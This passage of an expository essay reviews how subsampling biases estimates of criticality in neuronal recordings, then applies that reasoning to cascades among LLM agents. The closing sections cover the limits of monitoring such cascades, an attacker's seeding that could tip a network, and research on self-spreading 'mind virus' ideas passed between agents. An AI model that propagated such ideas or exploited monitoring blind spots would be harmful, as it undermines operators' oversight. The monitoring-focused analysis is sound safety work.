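The exponent depended on the bin length, though. Shorter bins gave a steeper line and longer bins a shallower one, and Beggs and Plenz got 3/2 by matching the bin length to the average interval between events on the array. Neto, Spitzner and Priesemann (2019) point out in *A unified picture of neuronal avalanches arises from the understanding of sampling* that this dependence is unexpected in a system that organises itself to the critical point. Quiet periods should separate its cascades, so the exponent should stay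 about the same over a wide range of bin lengths.

### Hidden, split and merged cascades

Levina and Priesemann start with the easiest kind of partial log, in which each event is included independently with probability α and the analyst knows which cascade it belongs to. A cascade with s logged events may have had any number k of missed ones, so

P_log(s) = Σ P(s + k) × C(s + k, s) × α^s × (1 − α)^k.

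The sum runs over all k from 0 upwards, and C(s + k, s) is the number of ways to choose s events out of s + k.

A log that records 10% of events misses 90% of single-event cascades and 35% of ten-event cascades, but only 0.5% of those with 50 events. At m = 1, about 61% of all cascades do not appear in the log. Among those that do, the smallest sizes deviate from the power law, but the large sizes still follow it.

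Usually the analyst has only the times of events and must find the cascades by looking for gaps. If a cascade passes through unlogged units for a few steps, it looks like two. Levina and Priesemann simulated a critical network of 16,384 units and sampled 128 of them. The cascade sizes deviated from the power law when the time bins were shorter than 16 steps, but followed it with the expected exponent of 1.5 when the bins were 32 steps or longer.

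Long bins worked there because each simulated cascade finished before the next one began. With steady outside input, bins long enough to bridge the gaps also merge unrelated cascades. In the earlier network with m = 0.9 and 100 events per step, a complete log never has an empty step, so this method finds a single endless cascade. In a 1% log, about 37% of steps are empty, and the runs between them contain about four logged events on average. A real cascade has ten events on average and contributes an average of only 0.1 logged events, so the runs are mostly unrelated events grouped by chance.

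An operator could avoid the problem by labelling every message with the cascade it belongs to. But with a complete, labelled log, the operator could calculate m = 1 − 1/S from the average cascade size S and wouldn't need a power law.

Window sampling causes a different distortion. Levina and colleagues illustrate it with the Bak–Tang–Wiesenfeld model, in which activity spreads only between neighbours. When they recorded every unit in a small window of N units, the distribution of cascade sizes had peaks at N and its multiples that the full data lacked. Cascades in this model are compact, so a large one tends to activate every unit in the window, sometimes more than once. Analysts usually read a peak at the largest sizes as a sign of a supercritical network. A log of one close-knit team of agents might have a similar peak if large cascades usually involve the whole team.

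### Thinning the log further

If sampling is random and the cascades are separate, Levina and Priesemann can recover the full distribution with what they call subsampling scaling:

P(s) ≈ α × P_log(αs).

Cascades of 995, 1,000 and 1,005 events all leave about 100 events in a 10% log. Each logged size therefore covers ten true sizes, so cascades with 100 logged events are ten times as common in the log as cascades of exactly 1,000 events are in the network. Multiplying the logged frequency by α, here 0.1, corrects for this.

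The formula also provides a test that works when α is unknown. The analyst discards more units at random, keeping perhaps a half, then a quarter, then an eighth. Each time, the analyst plots the sizes and rescales the curve by the number of units kept. For a critical network the rescaled curves should coincide, apart from the smallest sizes. For a subcritical one they shouldn't, because sampling changes the exponential tail in a different way. If the true tail falls as e^(−λs), the logged tail falls at a rate of

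λ_log = ln(1 + (e^λ − 1)/α).

The curves coincide only if this is close to λ/α, which requires λ to be much smaller than α.

Levina and Priesemann's subcritical simulations had m = 0.9, and the curves failed to coincide, as predicted. Applying their formula to the branching model's λ suggests that the test is much weaker closer to the critical point:

| m | Share of events logged | Rate needed for the curves to coincide (λ/α) | Actual rate (λ_log) |
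|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.050 | 0.049 |

At m = 0.99, thinning a 1% log to 0.1% would barely separate the curves. An operator could use this method to rule out criticality if m were 0.9, but would probably mistake a network at m = 0.99 for a critical one.

The recordings of the cultured rat neurons mentioned earlier covered roughly 0.1% of each network, at several ages up to about five weeks. The test's curves coincided for the more mature cultures but not for the young ones. Changing the bin from 0.25 to 8 milliseconds hardly affected cascade sizes in the mature cultures, which suggests that pauses separated the cascades. Such pauses are unlikely in a network with a steady stream of outside requests.

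The length of the power law is stronger evidence than the matching curves. It covered about three orders of magnitude in the mature cultures, so Levina and Priesemann predict about six for the full network. In the simplest branching model, the power law reaches 1,000 logged spikes in a 0.1% sample only if m is above roughly 0.998. Some mature cultures also had too many cascades of around 5,000 spikes, about 2 in every 10,000 cascades. Levina and Priesemann think the cells' physiology is a likelier cause than supercriticality, because in supercritical models the excess usually appears at a cascade size equal to the number of sampled units, which was 58.

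### Counting the same activity twice

In recordings from living animals, local field potentials usually produce power laws, while spikes from individual neurons in awake animals usually don't. *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings* compared both in the cortex of cats, monkeys and humans. Cascades of spikes from up to 160 neurons never clearly followed a power law. Cascades of negative peaks in the field potentials appeared to follow one, but so did cascades of positive peaks, which are less directly related to neurons firing. Stricter statistical tests did not confirm the power law.

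Neto and colleagues suspected that the electrodes caused some of this disagreement. They simulated 160,000 neurons on a flat sheet, each connected to about 1,000 neighbours, with m set to 0, 0.9, 0.98 or 0.999. They adjusted the outside input so that neurons fired once per second on average at each value of m. They recorded two signals from each of 64 virtual electrodes on the sheet. One contained only the spikes of the nearest neuron. The other combined the activity of all neurons, with nearer ones counting more, as in a local field potential.

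With electrodes 400 micrometres apart and eight-millisecond bins, the combined signal gave almost identical power laws for m = 0.9, 0.98 and 0.999, all with an exponent near 1.5. Yet the measured autocorrelation times of these three networks ranged from 19 milliseconds to 1.6 seconds. Only the network with m = 0 looked different. All four networks could be told apart using the spikes of 64 neurons, 0.04% of the total, and in that data only m = 0.999 gave a power law.

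The combined signals were misleading because neighbouring electrodes picked up the same neurons. One burst of firing could register at several electrodes and look like activity spreading between them. The network's apparent state therefore depended on electrode spacing. With four-millisecond bins, the network looked supercritical when electrodes were 100 micrometres apart, critical at 250, and subcritical at 500. Changing the bin width could offset a change in spacing, so an analyst who tried several widths could easily find one that gave the expected exponent.

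The choice of bins affects results from spikes too, and this test used a simulated network with a single branching ratio. Still, the result makes power laws in field potentials much weaker evidence of criticality. A message log could have a similar problem if the sender's software, the recipient's software and a shared channel each record the same message. Unless the operator removes the duplicates, one message will look like a small cascade.

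### Recovering how size grows with duration

Another approach compares the average size of cascades with their duration. In the critical branching model, a cascade that lasts T steps typically has a number of events per step proportional to T, so its total size grows as T². Its average activity rises and falls over time like an upside-down parabola. If units are active independently, longer runs of activity don't have more events per step, so size grows only in proportion to T.

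Partial observation lowers this exponent. Studies of recorded spikes have often reported values of about 1.3. Carvalho, Fontenele and colleagues (2021) showed in *Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain* that subsampling a critical model can account for such values. Srinivasan, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the true exponent of 2 in *The recovery of parabolic avalanches in spatially subsampled neuronal networks at criticality*. Their simulated network had a million neurons, all connected to one another, and outside input started about 20 spikes per step.

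The method combined several time steps into one to bridge gaps in a cascade, and counted a combined step as active only if it contained enough spikes, to reduce the merging of unrelated cascades. This recovered the exponent of 2 from 0.1% of the neurons, but not from 0.01%. The 0.1% sample contained 1,000 neurons, so the same fraction of a much smaller network probably wouldn't work as well. The method also didn't recover the separate exponents for size and duration at the same time, so it can't reconstruct the full statistics of the cascades.

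The recovery worked only close to the critical point. Srinivasan and colleagues put the limit at a change of about 1.4% in the strength of inhibition, from 3.5 to 3.55 times that of excitation. Excitation and inhibition nearly cancel in their network, so this small change lowers net excitation by about 10%. With 80% excitatory neurons and 20% inhibitory ones, net excitation per spike is proportional to 0.8 − 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.10 at the critical point and 0.09 at the limit. If m is proportional to net excitation, m is about 0.9 at the limit, so the method may not be able to distinguish an m of 0.98 from 1.

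They also found an exponent of about 2 in 17 half-hour recordings from the frontal cortex of five awake mice, over a wide range of thresholds. This is better evidence than a power law in sizes alone, because simple random processes tend to give lower exponents. But they compared the critical model only with its subcritical and supercritical versions. They didn't run the same procedure on unconnected neurons that share a slowly changing input, which would have been a useful control.

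### Non-critical systems that pass the tests

Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, ran that kind of control on the standard tests. Fontenele and colleagues had used these tests in 2019 on recordings from several species, in states ranging from awake to deeply anaesthetised, as well as on slices and cultures. The procedure fits power laws to the sizes and durations up to a chosen cut-off and checks that they fit better than a log-normal distribution, another curve with a long tail. It then checks whether the exponents satisfy

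(duration exponent − 1)/(size exponent − 1) = size–duration exponent.

A critical branching process satisfies this relation, because (2 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 2. The relation is a stricter test than a power law alone, because three separately measured exponents have to satisfy it.

Destexhe and Touboul applied the procedure to two systems that weren't critical. The first was the Brunel model, a standard model of connected excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The second was a set of unconnected neurons firing at random at a shared rate that drifted up and down, which is another case of slow outside drive. All 32,000 distributions they examined passed the power-law check, and the exponents also satisfied the relation for a range of cut-offs. They concluded that the tests can't establish criticality, and left open whether the brain is critical.

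Beggs, who co-wrote the 2003 study, replied with an even simpler example in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* (Beggs, 2022). He simulated two billion tosses of a fair coin, moving one step up for heads and one step down for tails, and treated each excursion away from zero as a cascade. The exponents were 1.32 for size, 1.49 for duration and 1.50 for how size scales with duration, which satisfied the relation to within 3%. The excursions' average shapes also matched after rescaling, another standard sign of criticality.

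The coin's duration exponent matches the size exponent of a critical cascade because both come from a fair random walk. In the cascade, the walk is the count of events still to check. The chance that a fair walk first reaches zero after s steps falls as s^(−3/2), where s is the number of events in the cascade or the time between the coin walk's returns to zero. The coin walk produces this exponent even though no toss triggers another.

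Beggs accepts that random processes can pass many of the tests, but argues that living networks differ from them in three ways:

- Their statistics depend on connections. Drugs that block signals between neurons disrupt the power laws, and in one experiment the pattern began to return after researchers washed out the drug.
- They transmit information. In slices of cortex, responses carried the most information about a stimulus when cascade sizes were close to a power law, and less when drugs moved them away from it. Unconnected neurons pass on little or nothing.
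- They have long memory. Beggs measures this by how quickly fluctuations grow as the time window lengthens. The exponent is 0.5 for a coin, which has no memory, but recordings from the human scalp give 0.55 to 0.85.

He also defends the idea that the Brunel model has a critical point. When he removed its constant random input and stimulated it with single pulses, activity faded most slowly at a particular strength of inhibition, and the network transmitted the most information near that strength.

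The drug experiments are good evidence that unconnected neurons with a shared input can't fully explain the recordings. They don't show that m is 1, because connections also shape cascades at m = 0.9, and a drug that changes m will change cascade sizes there too. Long memory is even weaker evidence, since an outside input can also have a long memory. The Brunel model remains a problem for the tests. Beggs shows that the model can be critical under gentle stimulation, but this doesn't explain why it passed the tests when Destexhe and Touboul ran it away from criticality.

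Destexhe and Touboul's narrower claim therefore still holds: cascade statistics from passive recordings can't establish that a network is critical. Beggs himself cites the MR estimator as an improvement and notes that researchers still disagree over whether brains are exactly critical or slightly subcritical.

The power laws reported among AI agents need the same controls. An operator can run the equivalent of the drug experiments more easily than a neuroscientist can. The operator briefly stops some agents from reading one another's messages while leaving outside requests unchanged. If the large cascades persist, outside input is probably producing them. If they disappear, the agents' replies help produce them, but the operator still has to estimate m.

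## What corrected estimates found in the brain

Wilting and Priesemann applied the estimator to recordings from rats, cats and monkeys and got an m of about 0.98. Neuroscientists had long disagreed about whether cortical neurons fire almost independently (m near 0) or form a critical network (m = 1), and this estimate fits neither view.

The evidence for independent firing comes mainly from neurons studied one at a time. The intervals between a neuron's spikes look random, and the variance of its spike count is close to the mean, as it would be for independent events. A network that balances excitation against inhibition can produce this kind of firing. Such a network responds quickly, and few of its neurons carry the same information.

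The evidence for criticality comes mostly from cascade sizes, but the idea also appeals to theorists because simulated networks at the critical point respond to the widest range of input strengths and transmit the most information. However, Wilting and Priesemann (2019) point out in *25 years of criticality in neuroscience* that criticality also maximises some unhelpful properties. Responses to the same input vary most at the critical point, and the network may settle too slowly to be ready for a new input.

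Subsampling can explain why single neurons seemed to fire independently. Wilting and Priesemann simulated networks with m = 0 and m = 0.98 at the same firing rate, and the intervals between a single neuron's spikes were almost indistinguishable. In both networks, the variance of a single neuron's spike count was close to its mean. For a whole cortical network, by contrast, their model predicts a variance about 40 times the mean when spikes are counted in four-millisecond steps, and about 4,000 times the mean when they are counted over several seconds.

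### Results from rats, cats and monkeys

The recordings came from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task, the hippocampus of foraging rats, and the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat shown no visual stimulus. With four-millisecond steps, the estimates of m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.984. The corresponding autocorrelation times, τ, ranged from about 100 milliseconds to 2 seconds.

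The lag-one estimate gave a completely different picture of the cat's cortex:

| Cat recording | Lag-one estimate | Implied average cascade (spikes) | MR estimate | Implied average cascade (spikes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 neurons | 0.271 | 1.4 | 0.984 | 63 |
| Single neurons (median) | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.954 | 22 |

An analyst who used the lag-one estimate on single neurons would have concluded that they fire independently. The MR estimate is much better, but with only one neuron it still falls, and the implied average cascade is about a third as large. With random subsets of at least about five neurons, the estimates agreed with the one from all 50. Wilting and Priesemann think estimates from fewer neurons differed because the neurons themselves differ.

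This is a useful check on real data because the estimate doesn't depend on how many neurons the analyst keeps, even though the fraction of the network that was sampled is unknown. But it can't show that the 50 neurons represent the rest of the visual cortex. A slow input shared by all of them would also give the same τ in every subset.

### The reverberating state

Wilting and Priesemann call the state they found "reverberating" because the effect of an input persists in the network for hundreds of milliseconds. They argue that the cortex benefits from operating between independent firing and criticality. It can amplify weak signals and hold information briefly, while keeping a safety margin against runaway activity such as a seizure. It can also change how long it holds information by changing m only slightly.

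The range of estimates they describe as narrow is narrow in terms of m but not in cascade size, since the average cascade grows from 27 spikes at m = 0.963 to 500 at m = 0.998. Using the share 1 − m, they calculate that typically only about 2% of spikes in these networks start from outside.

To check the model, they simulated a network for each recording, matched to it only in firing rate and estimated m, and compared other statistics. The matched network predicted the distribution of spikes per time step better than networks with m = 0 or m = 0.9999 in 15 of 21 recordings, and the cascade sizes better in 18. For the cat, it also predicted how the average correlation between two neurons rises from 0.004 in four-millisecond steps to 0.3 in two-second steps. In most of the rat and monkey recordings, however, the correlations were smaller than predicted.

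These are decent results for such a simple model, but the two alternatives had m fixed at extreme values, 0 and 0.9999, whereas the matched network's m came from the data. The comparison is good evidence against those two values within the branching model, but much weaker evidence that the branching model is right. Only 14 of the 21 recordings had slopes that followed the expected exponential curve.

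The exact value of m also depends on the assumption that a spike takes four milliseconds to trigger the next one. At the median τ of 247 milliseconds, a delay of two milliseconds would give an m of 0.992 and an average cascade of 124 spikes. A delay of eight milliseconds would give an m of 0.968 and an average cascade of 31 spikes. In both cases, m would still be far from 0 and the network would still be subcritical.

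Isolated tissue seems to be different. *Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue* (2016) reports branching ratios near 1 for most of its recordings from cultures, after accounting for subsampling. Wilting and Priesemann accept that cultures may be critical, and suggest that this may be because they lack outside input. If neurons adjust their connections to keep a steady firing rate, the formula A = h/(1−m) implies that m rises towards 1 as the outside input h falls, because the neurons have to get more of their activity from one another.

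### Could slow input explain the decay?

Slow outside input remains a possible explanation for these results. Cortical neurons might barely influence one another but all follow the same input, whose fluctuations take about a quarter of a second to fade. Subsampling adds to this concern, because unconnected units can look strongly critical in a partial recording if their inputs have long memories, as Calvo, Martorell and Roig (2025) showed mathematically in *Robust Scaling in Human Brain Dynamics Despite Latent Variables and Limited Sampling*.

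Wilting and Priesemann give three reasons to doubt this explanation. The first is that most recordings passed their rejection tests, but an input that drifts at random with a fixed memory also passes them.

Their second reason is that the cat saw no stimulus. This rules out a changing image as the cause, but the visual cortex also receives input from other parts of the brain, and that input can vary slowly even under anaesthesia.

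Third, they split the cat recording into 59 five-second windows and estimated m in each. The estimates varied no more than in a simulated network with constant input. This suggests that whatever produces the slow decay was stable for five minutes. That stability doesn't identify the cause, since the memory of an outside input could be just as stable.

In a fourth, more directly relevant test, simulated neurons that fired independently at a shared, changing rate failed to reproduce many statistics of the recordings. The strength of this evidence depends on which changing rates the simulations used, because a more complicated input might do better. In the monkey recordings, subtracting the input that repeats with each trial also made little difference, but this doesn't remove input that doesn't repeat.

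Cutting off the input and timing how quickly activity fades would be more convincing. Wilting and Priesemann cite an experiment that did this in awake mice. When the experimenters silenced the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, activity in one layer of the visual cortex faded with a time constant τ of about 12 milliseconds. The experimenters also concluded that about 72% of the excitation there came from within the cortex. With four-millisecond steps, that τ gives m = 0.72, which matches the 72% estimate. This supports reading m as the share of activity that the network generates itself.

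But an m of 0.72 is far below 0.98, and implies an average cascade of fewer than four spikes. Under anaesthesia, the same experimenters found timescales of several hundred milliseconds, closer to the MR results. Wilting and Priesemann conclude that m depends strongly on the area, the layer and the animal's state. Another possible explanation is that, in awake animals, much of the slow decay in undisturbed activity comes from the input that the experimenters had removed. Estimating m from undisturbed activity and then silencing the input to the same neurons would help distinguish between these explanations.

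### Can a driven network be critical?

Another objection is that the estimate is right but has been misinterpreted. According to *Quasicriticality explains variability of human neural dynamics across life span*, a network's response to a small extra input becomes infinite at m = 1 when the outside input is vanishingly small. With steady input, the response reaches only a finite peak, and a network at that peak is called quasicritical, meaning as close to critical as its input allows. On this view, an m of 0.98 might be the highest value that a constantly stimulated cortex can reach.

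The collision model that Zierenberg and colleagues used gives a rough idea of whether this could work. If each spike would trigger exactly one other in a quiet network, the measured slope is about 1 − a, where a is the share of neurons active in each step. For a given weak input, this is also about the highest slope the network can have, and the network responds most strongly at about this slope.

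If cortical neurons fire once per second on average, 0.4% of them are active in each four-millisecond step and the measured ratio should be about 0.996. The average neuron would have to fire about four times per second to produce the observed median of 0.984. The recorded cat neurons fired 7.25 times per second, which would give 0.97, but electrodes tend to pick up the more active neurons. Collisions could explain the whole gap only if the unrecorded neurons are also fairly active. Real neurons also need time to recover after firing, which would widen the gap somewhat.

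Wilting and Priesemann consider quasicriticality unlikely because the estimator easily distinguished simulated networks with m = 0.9999 from reverberating ones, even though the simulated networks were finite and had outside input. But the simulation they describe prevented two active neurons from activating the same target. Such collisions couldn't lower the ratio, so the test leaves out one of the main effects that could keep a driven network away from 1.

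They also argue that the reverberating state would serve the brain better than criticality would. This argument is based on usefulness rather than measurement, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out quasicriticality. Calvo and colleagues still find support for near-critical dynamics in whole-brain scans after allowing for slow inputs, but those scans track blood flow and don't measure how many spikes one spike triggers.

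Both networks give an estimate of 0.98, but their risk of runaway activity differs. In the quasicritical network alone, a single spike in a quiet period could start a cascade whose size is limited only by collisions.

### Estimates before epileptic seizures

If a seizure starts when m passes 1, estimates of m might rise beforehand and give warning of the runaway activity. Hagemann, Wilting and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Assessing criticality in pre-seizure single-neuron activity of human epileptic cortex*, using recordings from 20 people whose epilepsy had not responded to medical treatment. Surgeons had implanted fine wires in both temporal lobes of each patient to find where the seizures began.

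The team compared the side of the brain where seizures began with the other side, and looked for a rise in m during the last ten minutes before a seizure. They started with 116 ten-minute recordings and excluded those with no usable neurons, which left 20 from seizure-free periods and 87 that ended at the start of a seizure. Most estimates of m were between 0.9 and 1, similar to those from healthy animals.

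They found no overall difference between the two sides (p ≈ 0.84). Of the eight patients with enough recordings for individual tests, two had a higher m on the seizure side, two had a lower m, and four showed no significant difference. In the hippocampus, m was a little lower on the seizure side. The team suggests that dead tissue or some compensating mechanism might explain this, but the difference disappeared when they included only the ten patients whose seizures stopped after surgery.

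Estimates of m gave no warning of seizures either. The team estimated m in 80-second windows, moved forward two seconds at a time, and no patient showed a consistent trend. On average, m was no different in the last five minutes before a seizure than in the preceding five (p ≈ 0.71 on the seizure side), and it didn't become more variable.

This negative result deserves some weight. The team included both inventors of the estimator, who had good reason to hope it would work. They had written down their hypotheses in a grant proposal, and they reported the failure instead of looking for another measure that gave a positive result.

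It doesn't rule out that seizures are runaway cascades. The network might cross the critical point in less than 80 seconds, or drift towards it over hours or days and then tip into a seizure by chance. Hagemann and colleagues cite one study that found signs of slowing hours to days before seizures, and another that found none in periods of 30 minutes to four hours. In a third, persistence rose during the last half hour in four of 12 patients, fell in four and didn't change in four. The wires may also have missed the neurons involved, since a seizure can begin in a small area with a sharp boundary.

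The fitting method may have made a warning harder to see. Hagemann and colleagues added a constant to the exponential curve, and this constant can absorb a very slow decay. They also excluded recordings that a straight line fitted better than the exponential, although they acknowledge that a short recording from a nearly critical network can look like a straight line. The analysis was therefore weakest when m was very close to 1, where a warning would be most likely to appear.

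Even so, these patients had seizures within minutes of estimates that looked normal. A monitor that relied on an alarm threshold for m would probably have missed the seizures.

### Measuring distance in bits

Researchers have since proposed measures of criticality that don't depend on a branching ratio. In October 2026, Sooter, Fontenele and colleagues introduced one in *Defining and measuring proximity to criticality based on univariate time series*. It measures how easily an observer could distinguish a network's activity from that of the nearest critical system.

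They first define criticality for a single series of counts. The analyst filters out the fastest fluctuations, rescales what is left, and repeats this many times. An ordinary series eventually turns into white noise, because fluctuations much slower than its autocorrelation time are unrelated to one another. A critical series never does, because its fluctuations are correlated on every timescale.

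To apply this to data, they fit an autoregressive model, which predicts each count from a weighted sum of earlier counts plus random noise. Such a model is critical if its weights add up to 1. They then search for the critical model that is hardest to distinguish from the fitted one. The distance between the two is the average number of bits of evidence against the critical model that each time step provides. One bit doubles the odds in favor of the fitted model.

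With only one earlier count in the model, the distance has a simple formula. Let φ be the weight on that count. The nearest critical model is a random walk, which always predicts that the next value will equal the current one. The mean square of its prediction errors is 2/(1+φ) times that of the fitted model, and the distance is half the base-2 logarithm of this ratio:

distance = ½ log₂(2/(1+φ)).

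For a complete log of a network with m = 0.98, φ is also 0.98 and the distance is about 0.007 bits per step. An observer would need about 140 steps for the odds to double. If m is 0, the distance is 0.5 bits per step and two steps are enough.

Sooter and colleagues applied the measure to the visual cortex of eight rats and to 13 recordings from mice, using spike counts in 40-millisecond steps. In both species, the cortex was closest to criticality when the animals were awake and farthest from it in deep sleep. They could track the distance in 60-second windows and use it to tell whether an animal was awake, in deep sleep or in dreaming (REM) sleep, with 94% accuracy in mice and 74% in rats.

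Earlier studies had disagreed about whether sleep or waking is closer to criticality, so a consistent result in two species is valuable. The result also suggests that no single number describes the cortex at all times. *Adaptive proximity to criticality underlies amplification of ultra-slow fluctuations during free recall* similarly proposes, based on a simulated network, that moving closer to the critical point could explain the unusual slow activity that occurs when people recall memories.

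The MR estimator measures distance by τ alone. Sooter and colleagues note that the distance usually shrinks as the longest timescale grows, but it could still vary more than tenfold with that timescale held fixed. For example, two networks may have equally slow fluctuations, but in one of them much larger fast fluctuations may mask the slow ones.

### Whether the distance survives subsampling

Sampling noise adds equal power at every frequency. The MR estimator avoids this noise by leaving out lag zero, but an autoregressive fit normally includes lag zero, so the noise changes its weights.

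If the model uses only one earlier count, φ is the lag-one estimate and has the same bias. Using more earlier counts reduces this bias, because the model can average out some of the noise. The table applies Sooter and colleagues' definition to random logs of a network with m = 0.98, again assuming Poisson triggering.

| Share of events logged | Distance with one earlier count (bits per step) | Distance with ten earlier counts (bits per step) |
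|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.023 |

With ten earlier counts, the 10% log gives nearly the right distance from criticality. The 1% log still gives more than three times the true distance, about what a complete log would give for a network with m = 0.91. Like the lag-one estimate, the measure tends to make a network look safer than it is.

Sooter and colleagues tested the method on simulations with known answers, including a Hawkes process and a network of 1,000 spiking neurons. The method estimated distances accurately except when activity came in extreme bursts, when it tended to overestimate them. But in the main text they report no test of whether discarding neurons or spikes changes the estimated distance. This gap matters because their own recordings averaged only 35 neurons in rats and 67 in mice.

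The comparison of waking with sleep probably still holds. The data for both states came from the same neurons, and if only m differs between the states, sampling noise exaggerates the difference without reversing it. Comparing distances across recordings with different numbers of neurons would be much riskier.

Conte and de Candia (2025), in *Inferring global exponents in subsampled neural systems*, found that the exponents describing the power spectrum stay stable under subsampling. This makes sense because slow fluctuations in a near-critical network can rise well above a flat noise floor. But Sooter and colleagues point out that such exponents don't measure how far a network is from criticality, even though they are related to it.

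An analyst could try combining the two methods by estimating b with the MR estimator, dividing the slopes by b to remove the sampling noise, and then fitting the autoregressive model. For a network with a single timescale, this should recover the distance from runaway cascades that the complete log would give. If the network has more than one timescale, it might also remove fast fluctuations that belong to the network.

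Nor does the measure solve the problem of slow outside input, because a random walk has a distance of zero whatever produces it.

Du, Liardi and colleagues (2026) proposed another measure in *Fisher Information Metric as a model-free measure of proximity to criticality*. Fisher information describes how much the probabilities of different activity levels change when some parameter changes slightly, and it peaks near a critical point. Because the true parameter is unknown in a real brain, they used the ratio of activity in one step to activity in the step before in its place. In three kinds of simulated network, the peak was tallest and narrowest near criticality. In recordings of 70 to 119 mouse neurons, however, the method could not clearly distinguish waking from deep sleep, although the data came from the same laboratory's public collection as Sooter and colleagues' mouse recordings. Du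 and colleagues suggest that the recordings may have included too few neurons or been too short.

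## How cascades spread among AI agents

Researchers can fairly easily record what an AI agent does in every situation it might face, which they can't do with a neuron in a living brain. They describe each situation in a prompt and repeat the query hundreds of times. Baumann and Starnini did this to predict how far a post would spread through a network of 1,000 agents.

### Predicting cascades from one agent

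All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and stated how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. The agent answered yes or no to whether it would share the post. At the start, a randomly chosen group of agents, the seeds, shared the post. In each round, the simulation queried every agent that had more contacts sharing the post than before. Agents had no memory of earlier decisions and could not take back a share, so a cascade ended when a round produced no new shares.

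Baumann and Starnini used four posts: two about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun rights. They tested each post on a sparse random network with two contacts per agent on average, a denser one with five, and a hub network in which most agents had three to five contacts but a few had over 100.

Separately, they measured f(j,k), the probability that an agent shares a post when j of its k contacts have shared it. They ran 200 queries for each pair (j,k), with k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

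Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as the fraction of them who had shared the post. Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared the gun post, an agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

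An agent gets another chance to share each time one more contact does. The probability that it has shared by the time j contacts have is therefore

1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(j,k)).

Baumann and Starnini used this in an existing theory of cascades on random networks to predict final cascade sizes. The predictions closely matched the full simulations on all three networks, although the police post and one of the migration posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

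This agreement is expected, because the agents responded only to the post and the two numbers. The failure of simpler measurements is more informative. Averaging the response over all numbers of contacts gave predictions for the hub network that were off by 17% to 38% of the agents. Giving every agent the response measured with 155 contacts usually did worse. This predicted that every post would sweep through every network from the smallest seed if the response depended on the fraction of contacts sharing, and that posts would hardly spread at all if it depended on the number sharing. A safety test that puts an agent in one large group chat may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves when it follows three accounts.

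An operator who controls the agents could use this approach to estimate the branching ratio, m, without a log, so missing messages wouldn't bias the result. The operator would need to know which agents read which others, and to repeat the measurements whenever the model or its instructions changed. The experiment covered one model, one prompt and artificial networks. Deployed agents also remember past exchanges and see who wrote a message and why, so their responses depend on many more variables.

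### Why a subcritical network can tip

When only a few agents have shared a post, hardly anyone has more than one sharing contact, so only f(1,k) matters. An agent with k contacts shares with probability f(1,k) and then exposes its other k − 1 contacts to the post. The branching ratio for small disturbances is therefore

m = Σ q_k × f(1,k) × (k − 1),

where q_k is the probability that an agent reached through a contact has k contacts in total. Well-connected agents are easier to reach, so q_k is proportional to k times the share of agents with k contacts. Under Watts' cascade condition, named after the network scientist Duncan Watts, even a tiny seed can spread through the whole network if this sum is above 1.

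On the sparse network, m was 0.79 for the gun post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. Agents with two or three contacts account for about 0.71 of the 0.79, so those with four or more seldom shared the post when only one contact had shared it. One agent sharing the gun post should start a cascade of about five agents, according to the formula 1/(1−m). If 16 agents each started a cascade and the cascades didn't overlap, the post would reach roughly a tenth of the network.

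The theory instead predicts that the post's reach jumps suddenly to about 73% of the network at a seed of about 1.6%, or 16 agents. In the full simulations, the average cascade passed half the network at a seed of about 3%.

Cascades interact because shares reinforce one another. An agent that declined after one contact shared may agree after a second does, and the number of such agents grows quickly as sharing increases. If every agent has ten contacts, 0.4% of agents have two or more sharing contacts when 1% of agents have shared, and 26% do when 10% have shared. The branching ratio therefore rises with the number of shares, and the network reaches its tipping point when the ratio reaches 1. Collisions between cascades instead lower the ratio as activity rises.

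The table gives the seed at which each post reaches half the agents, according to the theory.

| Post | Shares if 1 of 2 contacts has | Shares if 1 of 3 contacts has | Sparse network | Denser network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 100% | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Defund the police | 69% | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Limit migration | 41% | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
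| Stop migration | 4% | 2% | Not reached by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

On the sparse network, only the gun post has a tipping point, while the other posts spread gradually further as the seed grows. On the other two networks, every post has a tipping point.

An operator who correctly measured m as 0.79 in quiet times would have no warning of the jump, because quiet times contain only small disturbances. A news story that prompts 20 or 30 agents to share at once could trigger the jump, and so could an attacker who controls that many accounts. The MR estimator can't detect this risk from logs of quiet times, because it assumes that m is the same at every level of activity.

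These cascades are still limited because each agent shares a post at most once. That limit doesn't apply when agents can reply to one another repeatedly.

### Ideas that agents pass on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on once it adopts them. They used an automated search to find texts that spread well, so their results are closer to a worst case than to ordinary traffic.

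In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, keeping only what they had saved in files. At each step, the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings between agents that had just adopted an idea and agents that hadn't encountered it. The share of these meetings in which the second agent adopted the idea gives the transmission probability p. An idea tends to spread exponentially if m > 1, where m is p times the number of other agents that each adopter meets.

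The ideas that spread best took hold in roughly half of the meetings, and the rate held fairly steady after a small early drop. At that rate, an agent would need to meet only a little over two others on average for such an idea to keep spreading.

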